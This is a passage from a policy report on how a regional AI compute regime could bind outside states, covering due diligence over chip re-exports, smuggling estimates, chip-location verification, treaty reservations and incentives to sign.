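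A state is responsible when conduct that counts as its own breaches a duty that binds it. The acts of its ministries, courts, soldiers and customs officers count, even when an official exceeds instructions. A company's acts normally do not count, even if the state owns the company. The main exceptions are when the company exercises governmental powers, when it acts on the state's instructions or under the state's direction or control, and when the state later adopts the company's conduct as its own.

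The International Court of Justice interprets "control" strictly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat the rebels' own violations as American acts, because the evidence did not show that the United States had directed the operations in question. A government has much less control over a chip dealer to which it gives a tax break. But a ministry issues export licences itself, so if it licenses a sale that the undertaking forbids, the state directly breaches the undertaking.

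For unlicensed sales, the members need a promise that the state will police its companies. The legal standard is due diligence, and one of its oldest cases involved a private manufacturer with a hidden foreign customer. In 1862 a shipyard near Liverpool built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. American diplomats gave the British government evidence of the buyer's identity, but officials hesitated, and the ship escaped and destroyed dozens of merchant vessels. Britain agreed by treaty in 1871 that a neutral state must use due diligence to stop such ships leaving its ports. The following year, arbitrators in Geneva found that Britain had not done so and ordered it to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and two other ships.

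Due diligence requires a state to make an effort, but not to succeed. A state whose customs officers search carefully and miss a smuggler has met its duty. In 2010, in a dispute over pulp mills on the Uruguay River, the International Court of Justice held that a state must both adopt suitable rules and enforce them against private operators with some vigilance. A state that passed a strict chip law but hired nobody to enforce it would probably be in breach. A 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining added that the standard can rise as knowledge improves and can be higher for riskier activities.

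The drafters could reduce doubt about whether a government has done enough by naming the minimum measures: a licence for every re-export, checks on who owns each large customer, records that members can ask to see, and prosecution of dealers who lie. A member could then point to a missing measure without having to prove that the government should have tried harder.

Helping another state to break its own obligations can also be wrongful, under Article 16 of the 2001 Articles. It applies when the helper knows the circumstances and the act would also be wrongful if the helper did it. The eight neighbours cannot rely on Article 16 against the ninth state because the second condition is not met. Suppose the ninth state sends 30,000 chips to one member's government for a secret training run, knowing that the run breaches the treaty. The ninth state never accepted the ban and could lawfully carry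 out the same run at home, so it bears no responsibility for helping. Article 16 also covers only help given to states, so it would not apply to chips sent to a private developer.

An undertaking therefore needs its own clause on assistance. The Latin American promise "not to contribute in any way" to violations is a good starting point, but the clause should also cover help to private developers as well as governments, and require the outside state to stop companies from giving such help.

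### How many chips go astray

Smuggling chips past American export controls does not breach a compute regime, because those controls are national law, but it does show how much policing the duties on supply and re-export would take. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, estimates that smugglers moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is an Nvidia chip with about the same computing speed as the H200. The middle figure would be about a third of all China's AI compute.

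The range is wide because most smuggling never comes to light. Epoch AI first counted nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents in cases from indictments and press investigations. It then discounted for false or exaggerated allegations and scaled up the total, assuming that about a quarter of diverted chips had been noticed. It checked this against a second estimate based on the number of dealers in China's grey market and how much each sells. The two results overlapped, which is reassuring, although both depend partly on guesses about unobserved smuggling. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with an even wider range.

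Two groups of allegations account for most of the known total. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the American server maker Super Micro, a manager in its Taiwan office and a broker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the defendants' direction. The firmest figure for what reached China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025. The broker agreed to plead guilty in November, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). The co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and the manager is still at large.

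The other large case concerns Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. According to press reports cited by Epoch AI, Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, while Nvidia counted equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. On 8 December 2026 prosecutors expanded the Super Micro case, alleging that the defendants had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed, among others (The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026)). Epoch AI had treated the two cases as separate, and together they make up roughly 250,000 of the H100-equivalents in its list. If the prosecutors are right, the list may count some servers twice.

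Smaller cases follow the same routes. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, recounts that police arrested the owner of a Californian server business on 1 October 2026. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. EconoTimes reports that prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in August, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chip had entered China. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched trade records and found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million. It also found at least 56 restricted chips in purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

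Most of this is still allegation, and much of it comes from the government whose rules the smugglers broke. But even the low end of Epoch AI's range is about ten times what a developer needs for a 10^26 run in 100 days. None of it required the approval of governments along the route. Fortune (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade minister said Washington had asked the country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, and that the Malaysian government planned tighter rules. An obligation covering re-exports would require a transit state to do that kind of monitoring every day.

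These figures all exclude Chinese companies' use of rented chips abroad, which American rules generally allowed until November, so they understate how much compute a regime could lose through outside states.

### How members could see a breach

Export controls depend on knowing where chips go after sale, who uses them and for what. The controls themselves provide none of this information (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)). In the American cases, investigators reconstructed the chips' routes from shipping and payment records months or years later. By then a developer could have finished its training run.

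*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates ten methods that the United States could introduce within about a year. Six appear below with their ratings. The pairing of each method with a duty is this report's inference from what the method measures.

| Method | What it shows | Duty it would help with | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
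| Tracing export documents | Who shipped what to whom | Supply, re-export | Low | Low |
| Stricter customer checks | Who really owns the buyer | Supply, remote compute | Medium | Low |
| On-site inspection | Which chips are in the building | Re-export | High | High |
| Random return requests | Whether a chip can reach a nearby embassy in a day or two | Re-export | High | Fairly high |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a running chip is | Re-export | High | Low |
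| Audits of cloud capacity | How much compute each customer gets | Remote compute, hosting | Medium | Fairly high |

Location checks appear to offer the most benefit for the burden they impose. A trusted server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the response. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers a server in Singapore within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds or so. A smuggler could not make that chip appear to be in Singapore by delaying its reply, because a delay only makes a chip look further away.

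Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia is developing such a system, and a bill to require location checks on exported chips passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously in March 2026. However, the method has weaknesses. It cannot locate a chip that isn't plugged in, so a shipment could reach China before anyone plugged it in, although a chip's failure to respond would eventually raise suspicion if a registry recorded where it should be. Someone who took over one of the trusted servers could fake the timings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry most about the chip's secret key, because anyone who extracted it could impersonate the chip from another location.

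Inspection needs no new technology, but the Super Micro case shows how a smuggler can beat it. Prosecutors say the conspirators filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them before an American inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. They also suggest a cheaper check, which is to pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver those chips to a nearby embassy. Data centres already swap out faulty chips, so removing the selected ones would cause little disruption.

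Members of a regime would find both checks harder to arrange than the American government does, since it can make them a condition of sale. Eight neighbours with no chip industry would have nothing similar to withhold, and a powerful outside state would hesitate to admit their inspectors. That state might agree more readily to location checks, especially if the chipmaker ran them and reported only the country in which each chip was working.

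Governments already publish customs figures, so an analyst needs no further consent to compare one country's recorded exports with the other's recorded imports. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips, but it isn't proof, because customs categories are broad and two countries can record the same transit shipment differently. It would still be a fair basis for asking the transit state to investigate, and that state would have to answer under the sixty-day rule.

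For remote compute, the cloud provider is best placed to observe how the chips are used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a system in which a developer notifies its government or an international body before a large run, and the provider confirms the notice before giving access to the chips. The outside state could make this check a licence condition for its cloud companies. The provider also has to check who owns its customers, because a developer could otherwise use a shell company to avoid detection.

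Hosting is the hardest of the company-related duties to check, because it requires knowing what the chips are doing. Satellite images can show a data centre but not whether a training run inside it is banned or permitted. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres log how their chips spend each hour, and that inspectors rerun samples of the logged work to check the log's accuracy. If the unexplained hours are too few for a banned run, inspectors can rule one out. Rerunning the work requires a computer that both sides trust with commercial secrets, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult to achieve. Chip-based methods could avoid this problem, but the experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed widely about them. The most hopeful expected mass production within two years for tens of millions of dollars, and the most doubtful thought it impossible.

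Satellites are more useful against secret sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) judges that data centres with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, because they draw about 10 megawatts and need large cooling plants. At 1,000, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and at 100, everything fits in a 12-metre container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of open research. The paper cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

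Under the assumptions used in the earlier estimates, a site of 10,000 H100s could complete a 10^26 run in about 290 days. Satellites alone would therefore be a poor way to enforce a limit at that level, and a worse way to enforce a lower one. Both papers consider it more reliable to track chips from the few factories that make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. Much of the rest can probably be traced too, but around a million chips could still be unaccounted for.

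Technical monitoring can't detect diplomatic pressure, so the member that receives a threat or offer has to report it, and a government tempted by a loan may prefer not to. Members could agree to tell each other about any such approach. Sabotage leaves physical or digital traces, but the traces of a hacked registry rarely prove who hacked it, and the accused state will deny responsibility.

### Hard cases

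An outside state competes lawfully when it makes, buys or uses chips for itself and for customers whom the regime does not bar. It undermines the regime when it helps someone evade rules that apply to them, or penalises a member for following those rules. A worldwide training cap is an exception, because the outside power's own training can undermine it. Five cases show where this line is hard to draw.

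An outside power, most likely China, might build its own chips and sell them freely. Huawei was reportedly aiming to make 400,000 of its Ascend 910 chips in 2025, though Epoch AI judged at the time that Chinese supply was too scattered and too prone to defects for frontier training. Selling chips to a hospital in one of the eight neighbour states would be ordinary trade, but selling them to a developer there who plans a banned run would breach the duty on supply, if China had accepted it. The regime would have to define controlled chips by performance, since a list of Nvidia models would not cover Huawei's.

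The answer is different if the regime is a suppliers' group that refuses to sell to certain countries. China could fill every order the group turned down, and the group might collapse, but this would still be lawful competition. A state that has promised nothing has no duty to withhold chips from those countries, and the members can only try to win its cooperation with incentives.

A data centre across the border is a harder case, because no chip has to move. In 2025 Malaysia's government was looking into a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown in with hard drives full of data to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home, according to Fortune (2025). Registries and location checks would have revealed no problem, because every chip was where it was supposed to be. If a developer from one of the eight neighbours did the same in the ninth state to get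 round the ban at home, the ninth state would breach its duty on hosting by knowingly allowing it, or by failing to check.

But if the developer emigrates, founds a company in the ninth state and trains the model there, the ninth state should be free to host it. Otherwise the neighbours would be making law for its residents. To stop developers from escaping the ban by moving only on paper, the drafters would need a test, such as where most of the staff work and who will control the finished model.

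Open weights raise a different problem. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without repeating that training. Suppose a company in the ninth state lawfully trains a model far above the neighbours' limit and publishes the weights. People in the region now have the kind of model their governments tried to prevent, and nobody can recall it. Yet none of the six duties forbids the release, because it involved no barred buyer or hidden customer and the company offered the same files to everyone.

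If the members care about having such models as well as training them, they need a domestic rule on use and a separate promise from outside states about publication. They would struggle to get that promise from Washington. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule created an export-control category for model weights, but the November rule removed it, according to Morrison Foerster. A developer who starts from downloaded weights needs far less training to reach the same ability, but the members can close this gap themselves by counting the FLOP already spent on the starting model towards their limit.

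Stockpiling is easier to judge, because under the 2001 Articles a state breaches a duty only if the duty bound it when it acted. Buying or selling chips before an undertaking starts is therefore lawful, even if it is unhelpful. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up 366% in a year, and Tom's Hardware linked the surge partly to buyers hurrying to beat the AI Diffusion Rule, which the US government never enforced. An undertaking can still govern stockpiled chips after it starts. It could require a declaration of all listed chips on the first day and apply the hosting and rental limits to old and new chips alike. The American rule works this way for rented compute. It gave data centres that already supplied significant amounts to Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence.

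The last case is an outside power that cuts off a member's chip supply. States may generally choose their trading partners, and World Trade Organization rules restrict export bans but make a broad exception for national security. So the duty on pressure cannot forbid every refusal to sell. A refusal breaches it only when the power makes supply conditional on the member leaving or loosening the regime. A letter from the ninth state's trade minister saying that exports will resume once the neighbours drop their inspections would be enough to prove a breach, but if exports simply stopped a month after the inspections began, the members would have only a suspicion.

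A power may also cut supplies because a member leaks chips, and the cut might even help the regime. The November rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security warned that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face import restrictions or a lower status under American export rules. Chips going to companies with American headquarters are exempt from the licence requirement if the sender reports the shipments. A Malaysian cloud company may therefore have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in Malaysia does not need.

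If those five countries formed a regime, they could reasonably suspect that the licences served American business as well as security. They could not call the licences a breach, because the United States has not tied the licences to any regional limit. An undertaking could require an outside power that restricts the supply of chips to a member to publish its reasons, say what would end the restriction, and apply the same test to its own companies. This would make the motive easier to judge.

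## Reservations, and signatures without ratification

An outside power could ratify a protocol containing all six duties but attach a one-sentence reservation exempting any measure it considers necessary for its security. It would get the credit for joining and remain free to do as it liked. It could also sign the protocol and never ratify it. The nuclear powers have done versions of both, and in 2012 Southeast Asian governments postponed a signing because of the conditions some powers wanted to attach.

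### When a declaration is really a reservation

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a reservation as a unilateral statement, "however phrased or named", that a state makes when signing, ratifying or joining a treaty in order "to exclude or to modify the legal effect" of certain provisions for itself. The International Law Commission's 2011 Guide to Practice on Reservations to Treaties defines an interpretative declaration as a statement that aims only to "specify or clarify" what a treaty or some of its provisions mean.

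A reservation differs from an interpretative declaration in the legal effect the state is trying to produce. A lawyer identifies that effect by reading the statement in its ordinary meaning and comparing it with the treaty. Suppose a protocol forbids the ninth state to host banned training runs in "any data centre on its territory". If that state declares that it understands "data centre" to mean a building used mainly for computing, it has chosen one reasonable meaning of a vague term, and the statement is an interpretative declaration. If it declares that it understands "data centre" to exclude those of its armed forces, it has removed part of the duty, and the statement is a reservation despite the word "understands".

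Courts can treat a state's declaration as a reservation even if the state calls it something else. Switzerland joined the European Convention on Human Rights in 1974 with an "interpretative declaration" that narrowed the right to a fair hearing. In a 1988 case brought by a woman fined over an unauthorised demonstration in Lausanne, the European Court of Human Rights treated the declaration as a reservation, found it invalid and held Switzerland to the full right.

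Even where a treaty allows reservations, Article 19 of the Vienna Convention rules out any that are incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Under the Commission's guide, a reservation fails if it affects an essential element of the treaty and so undermines the reason for having it. The ninth state could perhaps exempt its military data centres, since the rest of the duty would still mean something, but it could not reserve the right to exempt whichever data centres its government chose.

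### What the powers attached to the Latin American protocol

Additional Protocol II adopts the Tlatelolco treaty's clause forbidding reservations. France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States all attached statements to the protocol anyway, but none called them reservations.

Some of the statements concern transit, which the treaty does not mention. The United States and France stated that each member decides for itself whether to let foreign ships and aircraft carry nuclear weapons through. The Soviet Union declared that allowing transit in any form would contradict the treaty's aims. China said it would not send nuclear weapons across the members' territory, waters or airspace. Given the treaty's omission, all of these are probably genuine interpretations, but the powers have ratified the same text with incompatible ideas of what it allows. The issue is practical, since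 Britain acknowledged in 2003 that ships in its 1982 Falklands task force had carried nuclear depth charges, though it said none had entered the islands' territorial waters.

The statements about attacks go further. Britain declared that it would be free to reconsider how far the protocol bound it if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-weapon state. The Soviet Union claimed the same freedom and extended it to any act incompatible with a member's non-nuclear status. Since Article 3 of the protocol contains no exceptions to the promise of non-use, both statements look like reservations under the Commission's test.

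The United States was less direct. It said that an attack by a member with a nuclear-weapon state's help would be incompatible with the member's own obligations under Article 1 of the treaty, but did not say how it might respond. In form this is an interpretation, though a strained one, because Article 1 is about nuclear weapons and does not mention conventional attacks. France declared that its promise would not limit its right of self-defence under the UN Charter. This may be the broadest of the four statements, despite sounding the mildest, because nuclear powers generally say that they would use nuclear weapons only in defence.

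Because reservations were banned, a power that wanted an exception had to either stay out or call the exception something else. The ban may even have helped the powers that relabeled their exceptions, because under the guide, a statement is presumed not to be a reservation if the treaty forbids reservations. A critic therefore has to show that the statement changes the treaty's effect.

OPANAL, the agency that oversees the Tlatelolco treaty, told the United Nations in May 2025 that some of the declarations act as "de facto reservations". It objects to the conditions about aggression and to refusals to recognise the zone's full area. OPANAL has used the Commission's guidelines to draw up memorandums recommending changes to the declarations, and its members have proposed a road map for talks. Argentina has gone furthest, demanding that the powers withdraw the declarations altogether.

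The region has little legal leverage because objections to a reservation normally come from the other parties to the treaty, and the only parties to Additional Protocol II are the nuclear powers themselves. *Advancing Regional Security*, the United States' paper for the new UN study of the zones, recognises this when it says that zone members "could, and should, politically oppose" a statement that conflicts with a protocol's purpose. If the region won the legal argument, it might also lose the nuclear power's promise. The guide presumes that a state whose reservation is invalid is bound without it, but the state can reply that it will not be bound on those terms.

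The United States argues that such statements are normal practice and have not harmed the existing zones. The claim about harm is hard to test, because no member of the Latin American zone has fought one of these powers alongside a nuclear ally. In a compute regime, an exception would probably be used much sooner, since companies ask for chips every week. The drafters would be wise to give every member a formal right to object to an outside power's statement.

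### The Bangkok protocol

Southeast Asian states have taken a harder line. The ten that signed the Bangkok treaty in December 1995 all now belong to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which negotiates with the nuclear powers over the treaty's protocol. As drafted, the protocol would bar those powers from using nuclear weapons anywhere in the zone, including the members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones.

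Besides the zone's size, the nuclear powers object to its unclear boundaries. According to NTI's *Southeast Asian Nuclear-Weapon-Free-Zone (SEANWFZ) Treaty (Bangkok Treaty)*, a guide from a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, they complained that nobody has clearly defined these shelves and economic zones in the South China Sea, where several states' claims overlap. A power that signed would not know exactly where its promise applied. The nuclear powers also feared limits on the passage of nuclear-powered ships, and the United States found the treaty unclear on port calls by ships that may carry nuclear weapons. Since the Nixon administration, the United States has judged every proposed zone by seven criteria, including that the zone must not restrict navigation rights on the high seas.

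In November 2011 the two sides seemed to have settled their main differences, and ASEAN planned a signing in Phnom Penh the following July. Some of the powers then said they would attach statements, including reservations. ASEAN postponed the signing to study how these would affect the treaty. It also put off a separate memorandum that China was due to sign on 10 July. No one signed at the next summit, in November 2012.

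Accounts differ on which states were responsible. ASEAN's own paper for the UN study, *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, blames declarations or reservations by Russia, France and the United Kingdom. NTI adds the United States, probably correctly, because the United States says it has worked for a decade to ease ASEAN's concerns about the statement it would make when ratifying.

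Until 2023 ASEAN wanted all five powers to sign together without reservations, so the most reluctant power could hold up the rest. That July its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting any one power sign alone if it first promised in writing to attach no reservations. A year later Cambodia's foreign minister described the offer as "first-come-first-serve", according to The Phnom Penh Post. ASEAN (2026) confirmed the offer in the chair's statement from its May summit and encouraged experts from both sides to look for ways around the remaining differences.

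China responded first, saying in May 2025 that it was "willing to take the lead in signing" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Positions and views of the Government of China* (2025)). On 10 July Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, said China had committed to signing without reservation as soon as the documents were ready (Bernama's *China Will Sign SEANWFZ Treaty As Soon As Documentation Is Ready* (2025)). A week earlier he had said that Russia was also ready and that the United States was still reviewing the treaty. Britain and France have told the UN that they hope to sign, but have not said they would drop their conditions.

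No nuclear power appears to have signed as of December 2026. On 20 July 2026, the treaty's commission was still reviewing progress in the talks on signing, according to *Vice Minister for Foreign Affairs Participates in the Meeting* (Thailand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). ASEAN's leaders met in Manila in November, and *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (Xinhua, 2026) mentions no signature.

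Two analysts quoted in DW's *Will nuclear powers help keep nukes out of Southeast Asia?* (2025) doubted that a Chinese signature would change much. Joshua Kurlantzick, of the Council on Foreign Relations, thought China would lose nothing by signing, since it is unlikely to need nuclear weapons in Southeast Asia. Zachary Abuza, of the National War College, predicted that China would not comply, and the article points to Chinese missile submarines in the South China Sea. But patrols alone would not clearly break the protocol, because its main promises concern the use of nuclear weapons and the treaty lets members decide on visits by foreign ships. Firing a missile from those waters would break it, at least on the reading that worries the other powers.

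A signature without reservations could still come with conditions. If China and ASEAN revive their 2012 memorandum and state in it that the protocol does not affect China's maritime claims, China could argue that much of the South China Sea is outside the zone. The memorandum would then have the same effect as a reservation, even though China had signed without one. Members of a compute regime should therefore ask to see every side letter before they treat a promise as unconditional.

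### What the American signatures are worth

The United States has signed six protocols to the South Pacific, African and Central Asian treaties without ratifying any of them. President Obama sent the five South Pacific and African protocols to the Senate in 2011 and the Central Asian one in 2015. The United States says that in 2023 and 2024 the Biden administration briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Secretary of State wrote a letter urging ratification. The Senate has not voted on the protocols, so it has given no formal reason for not approving them.

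Earlier American statements suggest some reasons for the delay in ratification. When the United States signed the African protocols in 1996, a White House official said that they would not limit American options if a treaty member attacked with weapons of mass destruction. American officials then suspected Libya of building a chemical weapons plant. The map attached to the African treaty also includes Diego Garcia, an island with a large American base, although Britain and the United States say that the treaty does not apply there. Neither point explains why the United States has not ratified the South Pacific protocols. Lack of interest is a likelier explanation, since few American voters have heard of these treaties.

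The United States still cites the protocols as evidence that it has promised enough. It argued in a statement carried by UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, that its general policy and the "legally-binding" assurances in the zones leave "little need or utility" for another treaty. Yet it is party to only one of the five protocols that contain such assurances, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *United States of America*.

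A signature does have some legal effect. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed a treaty subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. The United States is not a party to the convention, but it has behaved as though a rule like this applies to it. In 2002 it told the UN in a single letter that it did not intend to join the International Criminal Court, whose statute it had signed, and that it therefore had no legal obligations arising from its signature.

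Article 18 does not require a signatory to carry out the treaty. A nuclear strike on Fiji would surely defeat the purpose of the South Pacific protocols, but lesser breaches might not. If the ninth state signed a compute protocol without ratifying it, it could probably keep renting chips to barred users in modest amounts. Its legal case would be weaker if it shipped 30,000 chips to a barred developer the week before ratification, because it could not get them back after ratifying. Members who need an outside power to start checking exports at once should ask it to apply the protocol provisionally from signature, which Article 25 of the convention allows.

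### The national-security exception

A power that did intend to ratify would almost certainly ask for an exception for national security. The obvious model is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the 1947 trade treaty whose rules the World Trade Organization now applies. Adapted for compute, it might read:

> Nothing in this Protocol prevents a party from taking any action that it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests.

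The words "it considers" make the exception self-judging, meaning that the state using it decides whether its conditions are met. Suppose the ninth state licenses the sale of 30,000 chips to a developer whom the eight neighbours have barred. They protest, and the ninth state replies that it considered the sale necessary for its security. They cannot answer that the sale was unnecessary, because the clause requires only that the state considered it necessary. In effect, the duty on supply no longer forbids any sale that the government wants to license.

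The state would still have to act in good faith. The members would have a case if a leaked memo showed that ministers cared only about a chip company's profits, but they couldn't count on such a leak.

Omitting the words "it considers" from a treaty's security exception can change the result of a lawsuit. In the 1986 Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that the American trade embargo on Nicaragua was lawful under customary international law but broke a 1956 treaty between the two countries. The treaty had a security exception for "necessary" measures. The Court noted that the exception did not include the words "it considers", decided for itself whether the embargo was necessary, and found that it was not.

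The trade agreement's own exception is narrower than the version above because it covers only listed situations, such as traffic in arms or an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it could check whether such an emergency existed, although both Russia (the defendant) and the United States argued that it could not. The panel then found that Russia's conflict with Ukraine qualified. With a list like this, the main rule still applies to most goods, because few governments can plausibly claim that trade in goods such as shoes is a security matter. But the American export controls on advanced chips rest entirely on national security, so a general security exception would cover the protocol's entire subject.

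A version that members could review might read:

> A party may supply or host compute that this Protocol otherwise forbids, for its own armed forces or an ally's, during an armed conflict and only as far as the conflict requires. It shall notify all members when it starts and stops doing so.

This concedes a lot, including wartime military training runs, but members could check whether there was a conflict, who the customer was and whether the notice arrived.

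If the protocol contains the self-judging version of the exception, nobody can challenge it as contrary to the protocol's purpose, because everyone has agreed to it. But the same words are a reservation when a power attaches them on ratifying, and they should then fail the test in Article 19. So members who can't get a narrow exception would do better to leave the subject out of the text than to accept a broad one.

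### Ban, list or review

Members could ban reservations outright, but states might then relabel their reservations as declarations, as happened in Latin America. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea guards against this by forbidding both reservations it does not expressly allow and declarations that claim to change its legal effect. A state can still write an exception into its domestic law. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, but the 1998 US law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. Such an exception is harder to challenge than a reservation, because the state never submits it to the other parties.

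A second approach is to list the reservations a state may make. The 1989 protocol to the main UN treaty on civil rights abolishes the death penalty and allows only one reservation, for the most serious military crimes committed in wartime. A state must make the reservation when it joins, send the UN the relevant law, and report when a state of war begins or ends. A compute protocol could treat the wartime exception above in the same way. But drafters have to guess what a power will need, and they may guess wrong because the field changes so quickly.

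The third is to allow reservations but make states explain and renew them. The Commission's guide recommends giving reasons. Under a 1999 Council of Europe convention on corruption, reservations lapse after three years unless the state renews them, and the state must explain to the monitoring body why it still needs them. This would suit compute, since an exception written for one generation of chips would come up for discussion before the next had replaced it. On its own, though, the requirement doesn't limit what a state can reserve in the first three years, and a powerful state may give the same brief explanation at every renewal.

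The most practical choice is probably to permit a short list of exceptions that expire after three years unless the state justifies them, and to ban all others. The rules should also require a written assurance before signing, as ASEAN does, so that members see any statement while they can still refuse it.

### Everyone with conditions, or a few without

Latin America has promises from all five nuclear powers, though four of the promises are qualified. Southeast Asia held out for promises without conditions and has received none, though it may soon receive one. For nuclear weapons, ASEAN's new approach makes sense because each promise is useful by itself. A Chinese promise not to use nuclear weapons against Vietnam would give Vietnam one fewer power to fear, whatever the United States does.

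Promises on compute depend on one another much more than those ASEAN seeks. If China fully accepts a duty not to host a region's banned training runs and the United States accepts nothing, a developer can rent from an American company. The region would be better off if both accepted the duty with an exception for military work and otherwise kept to it, because a commercial developer would then have no obvious place to rent. Members of a compute regime therefore have more reason than ASEAN to accept conditions in return for having every major supplier join.

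However, they should insist that the conditions match. If one power exempts small cloud companies and another exempts research institutes, a developer can look for whichever exception fits. Reservations also work in both directions between the parties to a treaty. If the United States exempted its military runs from a worldwide training cap, it could not object to China making the same runs, which might persuade Washington to keep its exception narrow. That pressure would be weaker in a regional protocol, because the eight neighbours have no large military runs to exempt.

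A self-judging exception is not worth accepting, even if every power would sign with one, because the members could not show that any of those powers had broken its promise. The members would be better off if one supplier were fully bound and the others openly refused, since they would then at least know where the banned training was likely to go.

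## Why an outside power would agree

Outside powers might not want to sign even a protocol with clear duties and few exceptions. Each duty would require them to give up something, such as a sale, a customer or a means of pressure, and the protocol alone would give them nothing in return. The nuclear powers accepted similar terms in Latin America because they had no plans to attack the region. But American and Chinese companies plan to sell chips and cloud services almost everywhere, so their governments will probably sign only if they gain something by it.

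### What access has to be worth

A government first decides whether to sign and, if it signs, then decides whether to keep its promise. An example with invented numbers, which could be billions of dollars a year, shows what each choice depends on.

Suppose the members of a regime make most of the world's advanced chips, and they ask an outside power to sign a promise to stop supplying and hosting training that the regime bans. That business earns the power 10 a year, while access to the members' chips is worth 30 a year to it. If the members sell chips only to states that have signed, the power gets 30 by signing and 10 by refusing. If they sell to everyone, it gets 30 by signing and 40 by refusing, so it has no reason to sign.

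After signing, the power could still take the 10 in secret. Let p be the probability that the members catch the breach and cut off chips for a year. Keeping the promise is worth 30. Breaking it is worth 10 plus whatever access the power can expect to keep, so keeping it pays if

30 > 10 + 30 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

If the power's own chips improve until access to the members' chips is worth only 12, the same calculation gives p > 10/12, or about 0.83. If access is worth less than 10, no value of p is high enough, and the power does better by refusing to sign.

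The probability p depends on the members' resolve as well as their inspections. If they notice nine breaches in ten but punish only half of those, p is 0.45, which is enough in the first case and far too low in the second. Smuggling also weakens the threat. If an excluded power can replace a third of the lost chips through smugglers, it loses 20 rather than 30, and p has to exceed 1/2. Members can compensate by excluding it for longer. If the power loses access worth 12 a year for three years, it loses 36 in total, so p needs to exceed only about 0.28. But the members' own chip companies would also lose three years of sales, and would lobby to end the exclusion early.

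Outside powers have reason to doubt that resolve. In 2025 the Trump administration announced plans to relax its controls on Nvidia's H20 chip as part of a trade agreement with China. In Export Compliance Daily's *Allies Viewed as Less Willing to Derisk From China* (2025), the analyst Emily Kilcrease said that Washington was "showing more willingness to negotiate over things like export controls". Industry officials questioned whether allies would restrict their own sales the next time Washington asked. If outside powers can get chips by making trade concessions, they don't have to make a promise about compute to get them.

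### Trade bans in the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the best-known treaty that makes staying outside expensive. It first covered CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans, and halons, used in fire extinguishers. In the current text published by the UN Environment Programme, *Article 4* required parties to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties from 1 January 1990 and exports to them from 1 January 1993. Parties also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and stop importing those products from non-parties, and they may not subsidise exports of the technology for making the chemicals. Producers in non-party states therefore lost customers in the treaty's member states, and users lost suppliers there.

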